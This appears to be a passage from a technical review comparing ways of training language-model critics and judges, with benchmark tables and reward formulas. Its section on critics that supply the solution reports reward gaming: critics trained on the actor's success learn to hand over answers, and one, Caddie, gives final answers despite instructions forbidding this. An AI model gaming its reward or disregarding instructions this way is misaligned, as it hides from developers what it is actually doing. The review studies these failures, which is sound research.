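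The quality of the revision check may explain this pattern, because the check used exact answers for maths and apparently a weak reward model for code. But code may simply be harder to critique. Although critiques of maths and code improved, the share of revised answers that passed did not, going from 19.33 per cent before PPO to 19.26 per cent after it. Lan and colleagues attribute this to instability in how revisions are evaluated for these tasks.

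### Training without the revision check

To measure what the revision check adds, the team also trained a reward model on the pairs without it and repeated the PPO stage. These are the results on CriticEval:

| Training | Rank correlation with human scores | GPT-4's rating of critiques | Maths and code revisions that pass | GPT-4's rating of other revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.5815 | 5.71 | 19.33% | 5.78 |
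| SFT and PPO, with the check | 0.6328 | 6.07 | 19.26% | 6.33 |
| SFT and PPO, without the check | 0.6305 | 4.84 | 18.79% | 5.99 |

Without the check, GPT-4's rating of the critiques fell to 4.84, below the 5.71 achieved with SFT alone. The second stage therefore made the critiques worse when the pairs came only from penalty totals. Lan and colleagues conclude that the check is essential for stable reinforcement learning.

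The drop is large enough to take seriously, but its cause is unclear. The team doesn't describe how the critiques got worse. They may have become shorter, as the penalty rule would encourage, or deteriorated in some other way. If shorter critiques had missed important flaws, the revisions should have been worse, but GPT-4 rated them slightly higher than after SFT alone (5.99 compared with 5.78). The team also doesn't report repeating the training, which would show how much the results vary between runs.

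The correlation between the critic's scores and human scores was almost the same with the check (0.6328) as without it (0.6305), and both figures are higher than the 0.5815 for SFT. Better critiques, at least as GPT-4 rates them, can't be the main reason for this gain, because it also appeared when the critiques got worse. A developer who looked only at the scores would have missed that decline.

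Even the gain in scoring is uncertain. When the team was comparing SFT settings, a critic trained with the ones they finally adopted had a correlation of 0.639, higher than either result after PPO. The paper doesn't explain why the same settings gave 0.5815 in the main experiments.

### Pairs built from human labels

For Con-J, Ye and colleagues built preference pairs of judgements from questions that each had two answers and a known human preference between them. Their model judged each pair of answers eight times. A judgement was correct if it picked the answer people preferred, and incorrect otherwise. Each correct judgement could form a preference pair with an incorrect one, up to four pairs per question.

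Sometimes all eight judgements picked the same answer, which left nothing to compare. The team then told the model which answer was better and asked it to write a judgement to match. They did this once with the right answer and once with the wrong one, so there was always a pair to compare. These hints raised accuracy from 61.3 to 72.4 per cent for text creation, from 77.4 to 85.0 for maths and from 68.2 to 70.1 for code.

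*J4R* (2025) handles unanimous judgements differently when it trains a DPO judge for comparison with its own method. A 70-billion-parameter model writes 20 judgements for each example, which are sorted into correct and incorrect using a human or other known label. If all 20 agree, *J4R* uses the example to train the judge to give only a verdict, without reasoning. This avoids training on arguments written to fit a given answer, but the judge learns nothing about critiques from those examples.

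SFR-Judge, from Salesforce, uses preference pairs on a larger scale. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained it with DPO on about 680,000 examples. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), SFR-Judge's pairs cover critiques with reasoning, plain verdicts and response deduction, in which the judge works back from a judgement to the response. SFR-Judge did best on 10 of 13 benchmarks, according to the survey. Wang and colleagues say that even their 8-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o on the benchmarks that compare two responses. Lan and colleagues left SFR-Judge out of their comparisons because its parameters weren't public, so there is no direct test against MultiCritique.

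### What human labels cost and what they buy

Lan and colleagues object to labels mainly because of their cost. Con-J's three datasets contain about 220,000 comparisons, and a second annotator checked each label. At that scale, even a quick choice between two answers becomes expensive. MultiCritique's check needs no new labels, but it uses 32 revisions for each critique, so the surviving pairs alone may have required more than a million revisions.

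Developers can save money on labels by reusing the human preferences they collect to train ordinary reward models. Ye and colleagues trained a second version of Con-J on a public dataset of such preferences. Choosing the better of two answers also takes much less work than writing a critique.

In return, human labels provide a check that doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement of a critique or a reward model's score for a revision. They can also catch missed flaws. A critic that misses the undercooked eggs will probably rate the response too highly, and a human label would then count against its critique, whereas MultiCritique's penalty rule would give the same critique a total of 0.

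If two critiques both pick the correct answer, a label can't show which one has the better reasons, but MultiCritique's penalties and revisions can each distinguish between them.

Ye and colleagues found signs of this weakness in Con-J. They had GPT-4o rate rationales from five stages of training. As training went on, the rationales became more accurate but less consistent with the verdicts. The team suspects this is because the labels supervise only the verdict, which improves faster than the reasoning. The hints may also contribute, because the model is given a verdict and asked to justify it.

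Still, training with rationales had benefits. The team added artificial biases to the maths data, for example by making the better answers longer. When the bias affected more than about a third of the examples, a version of Con-J trained without rationales did much worse than the version trained with them on test questions where the bias was reversed. On ordinary test questions, the two versions were about equally accurate. Con-J's rationales also helped an untrained judge reach better verdicts, about as much as GPT-4o's did.

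On text creation, Con-J was 3 points more accurate than an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels, but on maths and code it was less than 1 point better. The 2024 version of the paper calls the two comparable, while the later version, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (2025), says Con-J outperforms the reward model. Much of Con-J's value therefore lies in the text it writes to explain its judgements, so mistakes in that text matter more.

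In one of the team's examples, soldiers have to lay a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three. They must lay the remaining 950 metres at 475 a day for the last two, but the first answer wrongly gives 700. Con-J correctly picked the second answer, but its rationale called the first accurate and praised the second for its slightly simpler expression, without mentioning the arithmetic error. This judgement would still match a correct label, so training could use it as the preferred example in a pair.

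## Can a critic be trained on whether its critique helps?

A newer approach to training a critic has a second model act on each critique and rewards the critic when the result is good, so nobody has to judge the text of the critique. MultiCritique also tests critiques through revisions, but only to filter preference pairs before training.

### The training loop

Researchers usually call the model that answers the query and then revises its answer the actor. In most of this work, only the critic changes during training and the actor stays fixed. One round goes as follows:

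1. The actor answers a query with a checkable result, such as a programming problem that comes with tests.
2. The critic writes several critiques of the answer.
3. The actor revises the answer once from each critique.
4. A program checks the revisions. A critique earns 1 if its revision succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. Training makes the critiques that earned more than the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

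The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If Rᵢ is the reward for critique i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, then the strength of the push towards that critique is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ.

Suppose the critic writes eight critiques of a program, and two of them lead to a version that passes the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successful critiques get advantages of about +1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, that program provides no training signal.

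This method works without reference critiques, severity labels or a stronger model to check each flaw, but it needs a result that a program can check, an actor that can use a critique, and enough computing power to run the actor many times. Most of MultiCritique's queries don't have a result that a program can check. For example, a program can't test whether a Viking's introduction has improved, so a reward model would have to score the revisions.

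### Critics for code

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this loop to programming. Their critic, CTRL, has 32 billion parameters and learned from 18,820 competition problems. Each critique has an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict of correct or incorrect.

The team used SFT to give the critic a reasonable start before reinforcement learning. They ran each program and turned the result, such as the test it had failed, into a hint. The untrained model used the hint to write a critique, and the team then removed the hint from the training example. CTRL therefore learned to write critiques as if it had seen the test results.

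Xie and colleagues first tried PPO for the second stage. PPO uses a separate network to predict how much reward to expect, and its predictions were unstable. The team thinks this is because a critique's value depends on all its parts together. GRPO avoids the problem by using the group's average reward instead.

These are the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, after one round of critique and revision. The actor is the model CTRL was trained from, and all figures are shares of the whole problem set.

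| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | | |
| Untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL after SFT | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Reinforcement learning added 3.4 points to the pass rate, and almost two-thirds of that came from breaking fewer correct programs. CTRL also beat GPT-4o because it broke fewer correct programs, although GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more incorrect ones. After five rounds, CTRL's pass rate rose to 16.24 per cent.

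CTRL also helped a stronger actor, GPT-4o, whose pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.61 to 23.03 per cent after one round. But on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o's programs did better with critiques from the untrained model (35.36 per cent) than with CTRL's (33.39 per cent).

With CTRL's critiques, 16.61 per cent of the actor's programs on LiveCodeBench ran out of time, compared with 10.54 per cent without critiques. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions, but one of their sample critiques suggests that CTRL sometimes recommends slow methods. The task is to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k 0s or at most k 1s. The program counts each kind efficiently and adds the totals, so it double-counts stretches that meet both conditions. CTRL's critique mentions the overlap, but also includes the false claim that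 the program doesn't consider every stretch. It then recommends checking every stretch one by one, which gives the right count but takes much longer on a long string. If the revised program passes its tests, the false claim receives the same reward as the rest of the critique.

### Why the verdict needs its own reward

A critic has to decide whether a response is wrong as well as how to improve it. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding only the revision doesn't reliably teach a critic to make that decision. They trained a critic with 3 billion parameters on school maths problems and compared three rewards:

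- The success reward is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The improvement reward is the success reward minus 1 if the original answer was already correct.
- The correction reward is 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for leaving a correct answer correct, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The success and improvement rewards made the critic too cautious, so the actor changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones but didn't get much better at fixing wrong answers. These two rewards probably had similar effects because they differ by the same amount for every critique of a given answer. The correction reward made the critic too aggressive, so the actor fixed more wrong answers but still changed correct ones to wrong ones.

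A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the critic thinks an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being correct. Suppose also that when the critic objects, the actor always spoils a correct answer and fixes a wrong one half the time. Under the success reward, approving earns 0.70 on average and objecting earns 0.15, so the critic should approve. Under the correction reward, approving earns only 0.14, so it should object. Neither reward gives the critic much reason to find out which answers are wrong.

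In all three cases, the critic became better at recognising either correct or incorrect answers and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is right, whatever the actor does next. In the second, the reward becomes

R = (1 if the revision is correct) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right),

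with a penalty for moving too far from the critic that came out of the first stage. The extra reward requires no new labels, because the program that checks the revision can also check the original answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the team reports an improvement of 9.02 per cent on tasks like those in training and 5.70 per cent on others.

CTRL's results fit this explanation. Its verdicts improved mainly during SFT, when the hints revealed which programs were correct. The average of their F1 scores on passing and failing programs rose from 61.2 to 68.6 per cent in that stage, and only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning on revisions.

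### Advice during a task

Both of these critics comment on a finished answer. An agent, which works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a search engine, may need advice before it finishes. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic called Caddie to give such advice.

During training, the team stops the agent at a random point, usually within its first ten steps. Caddie reads everything so far and writes 16 critiques, each with an analysis and some advice. The agent then finishes the task once from each critique, and Caddie's reward is 1 if the agent succeeds. Training has no SFT stage and no separate reward for verdicts. After training, the agent can ask for advice up to three times, at points it chooses.

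The main test is MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. The agent searches 20 supplied passages to answer each question. The team trained Caddie, which has 4 billion parameters, with an agent of the same size, then paired Caddie with three other agents. The table shows the share of 200 questions answered correctly, averaged over eight attempts.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Caddie |
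|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.56% | 23.25% | 46.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 34.75% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 45.31% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 34.44% | 51.00% |

The smallest agent's gain of 25.31 points is large, and nearly all of it comes from training the critic, because the untrained critic adds less than 2 points. The other agents' gains show that what Caddie learned isn't specific to one model.

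However, scores on the test may depend on more than good research, because an answer must match a reference almost word for word and the agent has a limited amount of text to work with. Kimi K3 does worse on its own than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that these constraints affect scores. Some of Caddie's benefit may come from teaching agents when to stop searching and how to answer.

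The benefit was smaller when the agent had to search Wikipedia. A version of Caddie trained for that setting raised the smallest agent's success from 10.38 to 21.13 per cent, but the agent already reached 16.06 per cent with an untrained critic. The other agents gained between 0.8 and 6.2 points. This version also helped with customer service tasks that it hadn't trained on. With Qwen3.8-27B, success rose by about 8 points on retail tasks and 4 points on airline tasks, but there were only 40 retail and 20 airline tasks.

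Training the agent worked slightly better than adding a critic. Direct reinforcement learning raised the 4B agent's success rate to 49.69 per cent with the supplied passages, compared with 46.88 per cent for the original agent with Caddie. Combining the two worked better still. A new critic trained with the improved agent raised that agent's success rate to 63.56 per cent, while the critic trained with the original agent raised it to only 51.69 per cent. The improved agent presumably made different mistakes, so the original critic's advice was less useful.

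### Critics and actors that learn together

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by training the critic and the agent at the same time. In its method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and receives a score between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again with each one. The agent learns from the new scores, and the critic learns from how much they improved on the first.

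If s₀ is the original score and s₁ is the new one, the critic's reward is

r = ln[(1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1)].

This gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. If the credit were simply the difference in scores, the critic would get little for finding the last small flaw in a good attempt.

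The team compared ECHO with ordinary reinforcement learning without a critic, and with a version in which the critic stayed frozen. These are the scores for a 4-billion-parameter agent:

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
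| Search (DeepSearch) | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |

The frozen critic hurt the agent's performance on two of the four tasks, most clearly on the science experiments. A critic that doesn't keep up with the agent can therefore be worse than no critic. But the comparison doesn't show whether the advice hurt because it was outdated or because it was poor, since the frozen critic never learned from the agent's results.

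ECHO's agent also learns to follow critiques. On WebShop, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that new attempts fixed the problem named in the critique 75 per cent of the time early in training and 95 per cent of the time later. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (2024) had already trained only the model that receives the feedback. Its automatic critic points out broken rules, such as a length limit or a required last word. The generator's reward is the best score it reaches during the exchange, so it learns to use the comments.

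### When the critic supplies the solution

A critic that is rewarded when the actor succeeds can get that reward by solving the task itself and letting the actor copy the answer. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on maths problems, the critic began to do this after a few hundred training steps.

Suppose a useful hint leads the actor to the right answer 60 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. A complete, correct solution that the actor always copies gets the maximum reward of 1, so training favours giving solutions over hints. The critic then becomes a second solver, and the success rate alone won't show that this has happened. If the critic is smaller than the actor, acting as a solver also limits how much it can help, because the actor may be better at solving the problem.

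Actors copy from critiques when they can. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), Gandhi, Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 advise a coding agent every five steps. On 50 software issues, they compared critiques that could include specific code and commands with critiques limited to general guidance.

| Critiques | Issues resolved | Cases with over 30% of final lines copied from the critic |
|---|---|---|
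| Detailed | 32 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| General guidance only | 22 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

Claude hadn't been trained as a critic here, so an outcome reward didn't cause the copying. But the detailed critiques resolved ten more issues, so an outcome reward would have favoured them.

One remedy is to choose tasks that the critic can't finish alone. Polezhaev and colleagues recommend Caddie for tasks where the agent still has to collect information or act on its surroundings. This only partly works. Caddie's instructions forbid it to complete the task, but in several of the team's examples it gives the agent the final answer to submit or the exact command to run. In one, the agent had already found the right paper, and Caddie quoted the full title and told the agent to return it. This was more helpful than the feedback from another critic, which sent the agent to check an irrelevant detail, but it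 was closer to an order than a critique.

Gandhi and colleagues instead control what the critic learns to write. Their critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learn to imitate general guidance from Claude Opus 4.6. The 4B critic is then trained with DPO on pairs of its own critiques, in which a language model has chosen the more correct and clearer one. Neither stage uses the agent's success as a reward, so the critic isn't rewarded for supplying a solution.

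These critics raised the share of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points for six agents. Some of this gain came from simple reminders. GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent that gained the most, submitted a solution only 36 per cent of the time without a critic. Its success rate rose from 21.6 per cent to 29.8 with an untrained 4B critic, 35.8 with the trained 4B critic and 37.6 with the trained 8B critic. Training mattered more for GPT-OSS-120B, whose success rate fell from 20.4 to 16.8 per cent with the untrained critic but rose to 34.8 with the trained one.

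The evidence that general guidance is better for small critics is weaker. An 8B critic trained on general guidance resolved 13.8 per cent of issues with one agent and 25.2 per cent with another. When trained on detailed critiques, it resolved 12.6 and 24.6 per cent. The differences are six and three issues out of 500.

CTRL and ECHO rely on instructions to the critic. CTRL's instructions forbid direct solutions, and ECHO's allow at most two general suggestions. Neither team reports how much the actor copies from the critique. Xie and colleagues show that programs change more after CTRL's critiques than after the untrained model's, but the larger changes could come from good advice or a solution in the critique.

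### What happens to locations, criteria and scores

None of these critics writes all the fields in MultiCritique's format, so their results give only indirect evidence about how the format would fare.

| Critic | Contents of the critique | Basis of training |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Analysis, suggestions, verdict | Imitation, then the revised program's test results |
| Critique-RL | Verdict on each step and on the answer, feedback | Imitation, then the verdict, then the verdict and the revision |
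| Caddie | Analysis, advice | The agent's final success |
| ECHO | Reasoning, up to two suggestions | The gain in score |
| Gandhi and colleagues' critics | Twelve types of error with evidence and a remedy, a status label, overall guidance | Imitation, then another model's preferences |

An outcome reward applies to the critique as a whole. In Caddie's training, for instance, every word of a critique gets the same reward signal. A field of the critique therefore improves only if it affects what the actor does or has its own reward.

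Suggestions should do well, since the actor acts on them directly. Locations may too, because an actor can't easily fix a flaw that it can't find. ECHO offers some support for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro classed its critiques on WebShop as fine-grained if they identified a precise error or decision, and the share of these rose from 13 per cent early in training to 42 per cent later. It rose even though the critic was instructed not to refer to specific parts of the attempt.

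Criteria and severity labels have less effect on the actor. For the response about boiling eggs, a critic could label the spelling mistake severe and the three-minute cooking time minor. If the actor fixed both, the critique would earn full reward and training would reinforce the wrong labels. The revision would also be the same whether the critic listed the cooking time under accuracy or completeness.

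This training could also make scores less accurate, since Critique-RL's verdicts got worse for some answers even though a verdict has only two possible values. Xi and colleagues could reward the verdict directly because each maths answer was either right or wrong. A score from 1 to 10 can't be checked that way, so a developer would need human ratings or another model's scores, which are the kind of labels this method was meant to avoid.

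The layout is easier to preserve. Polezhaev and colleagues give Caddie a reward of −1 whenever it leaves out a section, and Gandhi and colleagues found that SFT raised the share of correctly formatted critiques from 43 to 86 per cent. A developer could start with SFT on MultiCritique's data and then reward outcomes, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT critic. That would probably preserve the fields, but it wouldn't make the labels in them more accurate.

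A critic could be rewarded separately for judging severity if the actor fixed one flaw at a time and the developer measured how much each fix improved the result. None of these teams tried this. It would also require a graded result, because fixing one of two fatal errors in a program doesn't change the outcome of a pass-or-fail test.

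## How do sentence-level critics compare with Auto-J, Themis and other judges?

Lan and colleagues compared MultiCritique's critic with six other trained judges on two benchmarks, CriticEval and CriticBench. It had the best overall result on both, although some of the others are almost twice its size. It is less clear how much of the lead comes from its training data, because the judges started from different language models and some were designed for other kinds of test.

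### What CriticEval measures

In CriticEval, judges critique responses to nine tasks. Five are translation, summarisation, question answering, general chat and harmlessness. The other four are maths solved in written steps, maths solved with programs, code shown with the results of running it, and code shown without them. The developers took about 100 inputs for each task from existing test sets and collected responses of varying quality from many models.

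Lan and colleagues report four of the benchmark's measures:

- the rank correlation between the critic's scores for the responses and human scores
- GPT-4's rating of the critique from 1 to 10, which it gives after reading a reference critique that counts as an 8
- the share of maths and code answers that pass after five other models revise them using the critique
- GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 10, of one model's revisions on the other five tasks

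According to *CRITICEVAL*, GPT-4-turbo drafted the human scores and reference critiques, with the correct answers available for maths and code, and human annotators then reviewed and revised them. If the annotators left most reasonable drafts unchanged, the benchmark will favour judges that resemble GPT-4. GPT-4-turbo's own critiques average 7.90, almost the same as the reference critiques.

The developers also tested GPT-4 as a grader of critiques. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings when it had the reference critiques, but only 0.47 without them. People averaged 0.79, so GPT-4 is usable but less reliable than a person. It showed no sign of preferring longer critiques when it had a reference.

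Critiques with similar ratings can differ greatly in usefulness. When InternLM2-20B revised maths and code answers using its own critiques, which had an average rating of 7.53, 10.33 per cent of the answers passed, compared with 50.50 per cent with the reference critiques. Part of this gap may arise because the reference critiques were written with the correct answer available and could reveal it to the reviser. An ordinary critic can't do this unless it solves the problem.

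### What CriticBench measures

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, set a simpler test. Their benchmark has 3,825 answers to questions about maths, common sense, symbolic reasoning, algorithmic tasks and code, and the judge has to decide whether each answer is correct. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduces a dataset of solutions with and without errors, describes CriticBench as similar in aim to CriticEval but narrower. (A different benchmark from *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) has the same name.)

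CriticBench's scores for these verdicts don't depend on the text of the critique, so a judge that rejects a wrong answer because of a nonexistent flaw gets the same credit as one that finds the real mistake.

The measure is F1, with wrong answers as the positive class. Precision is therefore the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of the wrong answers that it rejects. This choice matters because 51.63 per cent of the answers are wrong. If p is the share of wrong answers, a judge that rejects everything has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

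F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.5163 / 1.5163 ≈ 68.1%.

A judge that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 50.8 per cent.

F1 can therefore rank a useless strict judge above an informative lenient one. Suppose 516 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A judge that rejects half of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the correct ones makes 258 justified rejections and 24 unjustified ones. It judges 72 per cent of the answers correctly, but its F1 is about 65 per cent, lower than that of a judge that rejects everything.

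Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt had large effects of this kind. GPT-3.5 scored 69.94 per cent when it gave only a verdict and 51.44 per cent when it wrote an analysis first. Vicuna-13B, an older open model, rejected 22 per cent of the answers with the verdict-only prompt and 4.8 per cent with the analysis-first prompt, and its F1 fell from 41 to 12 per cent.

Lan and colleagues probably still counted wrong answers as the positive class, because they used CriticBench's public code and their scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are identical to Lin and colleagues'. But this is uncertain because Lan and colleagues call responses with a score of 7 or more "positive samples". If correct answers were the positive class, the baseline would be the F1 of a judge that accepts everything, which is about 65.2 per cent.

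### The main results

The table shows most of the smaller models in Lan and colleagues' comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo for reference. The first three columns of results come from CriticEval. Llama 3 and Qwen2 are general models with no special training as critics.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores | GPT-4's rating of critiques | Maths and code revisions that pass | CriticBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
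| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.76 | 7.90 | 26.88% | 78.75% |
| MultiCritique (7B) | 0.63 | 6.07 | 19.26% | 75.66% |
| Auto-J (13B) | 0.36 | 4.21 | 17.69% | 67.41% |
| Themis (8B) | 0.38 | 4.07 | 14.43% | 42.57% |
| CritiqueLLM (6B) | 0.36 | 3.88 | 11.34% | 67.73% |
| UltraCM (13B) | 0.22 | 4.12 | 16.19% | 59.39% |
| Prometheus (7B, retrained) | 0.38 | 2.54 | 18.78% | 54.25% |
| TIGERScore (13B) | −0.02 | 3.39 | 15.45% | 56.28% |
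| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.37 | 5.04 | 17.69% | 70.71% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 0.50 | 5.47 | 16.21% | 45.66% |

On CriticBench, none of the other trained judges reaches the F1 of 68.1 per cent that a judge would get by rejecting every answer. Auto-J and CritiqueLLM come close, and untuned Llama 3 is only slightly above it. A judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones could still fall short if it were lenient, like the one described above. But Lan and colleagues don't report precision and recall, so a reader can't tell which judges are informative and which are just strict. MultiCritique scores about 7.5 points above the baseline, so it must be doing more than rejecting every answer.

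MultiCritique's lead over untuned Llama 3 comes from maths, where it scored 89 per cent to Llama 3's 78, and code, where it scored 79 to 76. Llama 3 did slightly better on the other three kinds of question. Llama 3 and CritiqueLLM both scored between 62 and 63 per cent on each of those three. Such similar scores on different tasks could mean that both judges reject most answers whatever the question, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

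### How close it comes to GPT-4

Lan and colleagues describe their critic as approaching GPT-4, and on CriticBench it scores only about 3 points below GPT-4's 78.75 per cent. However, that is the lowest of the three GPT-4 results that Lin and colleagues report. The others are 81.62 per cent, when GPT-4 gave only a verdict, and 86.04 per cent, when the prompt included worked examples. Lan and colleagues left out worked examples for every model because trained critics can't use them, but that reason doesn't apply to the 81.62 per cent result.

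The higher figures also cast doubt on their explanation for why reinforcement learning raised F1 on CriticBench only from 75.15 to 75.66 per cent. They suggest that models are nearing a ceiling because the benchmark is so hard, and cite GPT-4's 78.75 per cent as evidence. But if GPT-4 can reach 86 per cent with a better prompt, models still had plenty of room to improve.

On CriticEval, MultiCritique's critiques score 6.07 for quality, clearly below GPT-4's 7.90. The gap in scoring ability is less certain. The MultiCritique paper gives GPT-4-Turbo a correlation of 0.76, but *CRITICEVAL* gives it 0.64, which is almost the same as MultiCritique's 0.63. TIGERScore's correlation also changed, from 0.18 in *CRITICEVAL* to −0.02 in the MultiCritique paper, while Auto-J's stayed at 0.36. The MultiCritique paper doesn't explain either change.

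Lan and colleagues' summary of their progress on critique quality is also confusing, because it uses a different measure for each gain. They report "absolute improvements" of 19.8 per cent from SFT and 6.3 per cent from reinforcement learning. SFT raised the score from 3.73 to 5.71, a gain of 19.8 per cent of the ten-point scale, or 53 per cent of the starting value. Reinforcement learning raised it from 5.71 to 6.07, a gain of 3.6 per cent of the scale, or 6.3 per cent of the starting value. By either measure, SFT accounts for a larger share of the improvement than the quoted figures suggest.

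### How much the starting model matters

MultiCritique's critic started from a version of InternLM2-7B that already had a correlation of 0.39 with human scores, slightly higher than any of the six rival judges had after training. Auto-J and UltraCM started from the older Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 has a correlation of 0.31 on CriticEval, so Auto-J's training added about 0.05, compared with about 0.25 for MultiCritique's two training stages.

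Even that comparison may make MultiCritique look better than it is, because its starting model was a weak critic for its family. *CRITICEVAL* lists an InternLM2-7B model with a correlation of 0.49 and a critique rating of 5.20, compared with 0.39 and 3.73 for the version that Lan and colleagues started from. The finished critic beats both versions, but some of its improvement could have come from ordinary chat training.

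A fairer way to compare the methods is to train the same model on each dataset. Lan and colleagues did this with InternLM2-7B, using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on three GPT-4-generated datasets: Auto-J's, UltraFeedback (the source of UltraCM's training data) and the Feedback Collection (the source of Prometheus's).

| Training set | Responses | Correlation with human scores | GPT-4's rating of critiques | Maths and code revisions that pass | CriticBench F1 |
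|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.39 | 3.73 | 14.48% | 24.71% |
| Auto-J | 4,400 | 0.45 | 3.56 | 14.63% | 67.76% |
| UltraFeedback | 257,000 | 0.53 | 4.42 | 15.81% | 58.67% |
| Feedback Collection | 100,000 | 0.33 | 2.54 | 18.78% | 49.76% |
| MultiCritique | 32,100 | 0.58 | 5.71 | 19.33% | 75.15% |

MultiCritique's data still comes first on every measure, which is the best evidence that the dataset itself is better, but its lead in scoring shrinks. InternLM2-7B reached a correlation of 0.53 after training on UltraFeedback, only 0.05 below the result for MultiCritique's data, whereas UltraCM's correlation is 0.22. Most of the gap between the two finished critics therefore probably has little to do with their training data.

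MultiCritique's data has a much larger advantage over UltraFeedback in critique quality than in scoring. GPT-4 rated critiques from the same starting model at 5.71 after training on MultiCritique's data and 4.42 after training on UltraFeedback. Someone who needs only a score would therefore gain less from MultiCritique's data than someone who wants to read the critiques.

Training on just 4,400 examples from Auto-J's data raised F1 on CriticBench from 24.71 to 67.76 per cent, which is almost exactly the score for rejecting every answer. Scores of 7 or more are rare in Auto-J's training data. If the team also used 7 as the cut-off for a correct answer here, a model that had learned to give such low scores would reject nearly every answer. The untrained model probably accepted too many. The increase may therefore come mainly from stricter scoring.

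The shared training setup may also have put Auto-J's data at a disadvantage. Every model went through its dataset twice, so the one trained on Auto-J's data saw about a seventh as many examples as the one trained on MultiCritique's. GPT-4 rated the critiques of the model retrained on Auto-J's data at 3.56, compared with 4.21 for Auto-J itself, which its developers had trained on the same data. The gap was wider for revisions. On the five tasks other than maths and code, GPT-4 gave revisions based on Auto-J's critiques an average of 5.62, compared with 3.47 for those based on the retrained model's.

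The experiment also does not isolate the effect of critiquing sentence by sentence, because MultiCritique's dataset differs from the others in its queries, responses and teachers. It also trains the critic to write criteria and a reference response.

### What the data-efficiency claim means

Lan and colleagues say their method is 2.15 to 4.22 times as data-efficient as its rivals, but these figures compare cost rather than the number of examples. A model trained on 3,000 of their examples, which cost about $890, did better than models trained on all of UltraFeedback or the Feedback Collection. They estimate that those datasets cost between $1,915 and $3,758 in GPT-4 fees, which is 2.15 to 4.22 times as much.

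The 3,000 MultiCritique examples contain about 50 million tokens, roughly a quarter as many as either of the other two datasets. That reduction is similar to the upper end of the cost estimate. The advantage would look far larger if measured in examples, since 3,000 is between 1 and 3 per cent of the size of the other datasets, but MultiCritique's examples are much longer.

The claim doesn't cover Auto-J's data, which contains only 3.8 million tokens, less than a tenth as many as those 3,000 examples. Auto-J's data gave worse results, but it may have been more useful per token.

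The team also found that performance levelled off beyond about 12,000 examples, so a developer could have stopped there and saved about 60 per cent of the cost with little loss on these benchmarks.

### Whether the tests favoured MultiCritique

All seven authors of *CRITICEVAL* also co-wrote the MultiCritique paper, and Lan is first author of both. The benchmark is public, and nothing suggests that the team trained on its test questions. Still, people who design both a benchmark and a critic will tend to apply the same idea of a good critique to both, for example that it should find every flaw and suggest a fix for each.

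The team also used CriticEval results to choose MultiCritique's four critiquing models and two of its SFT settings. The choice of settings alone could account for a gain of several hundredths in the correlation with human scores. The developers of the rival judges could not use CriticEval to make such choices. CriticBench is more independent because a group at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong built it, and the paper reports no tuning on it.

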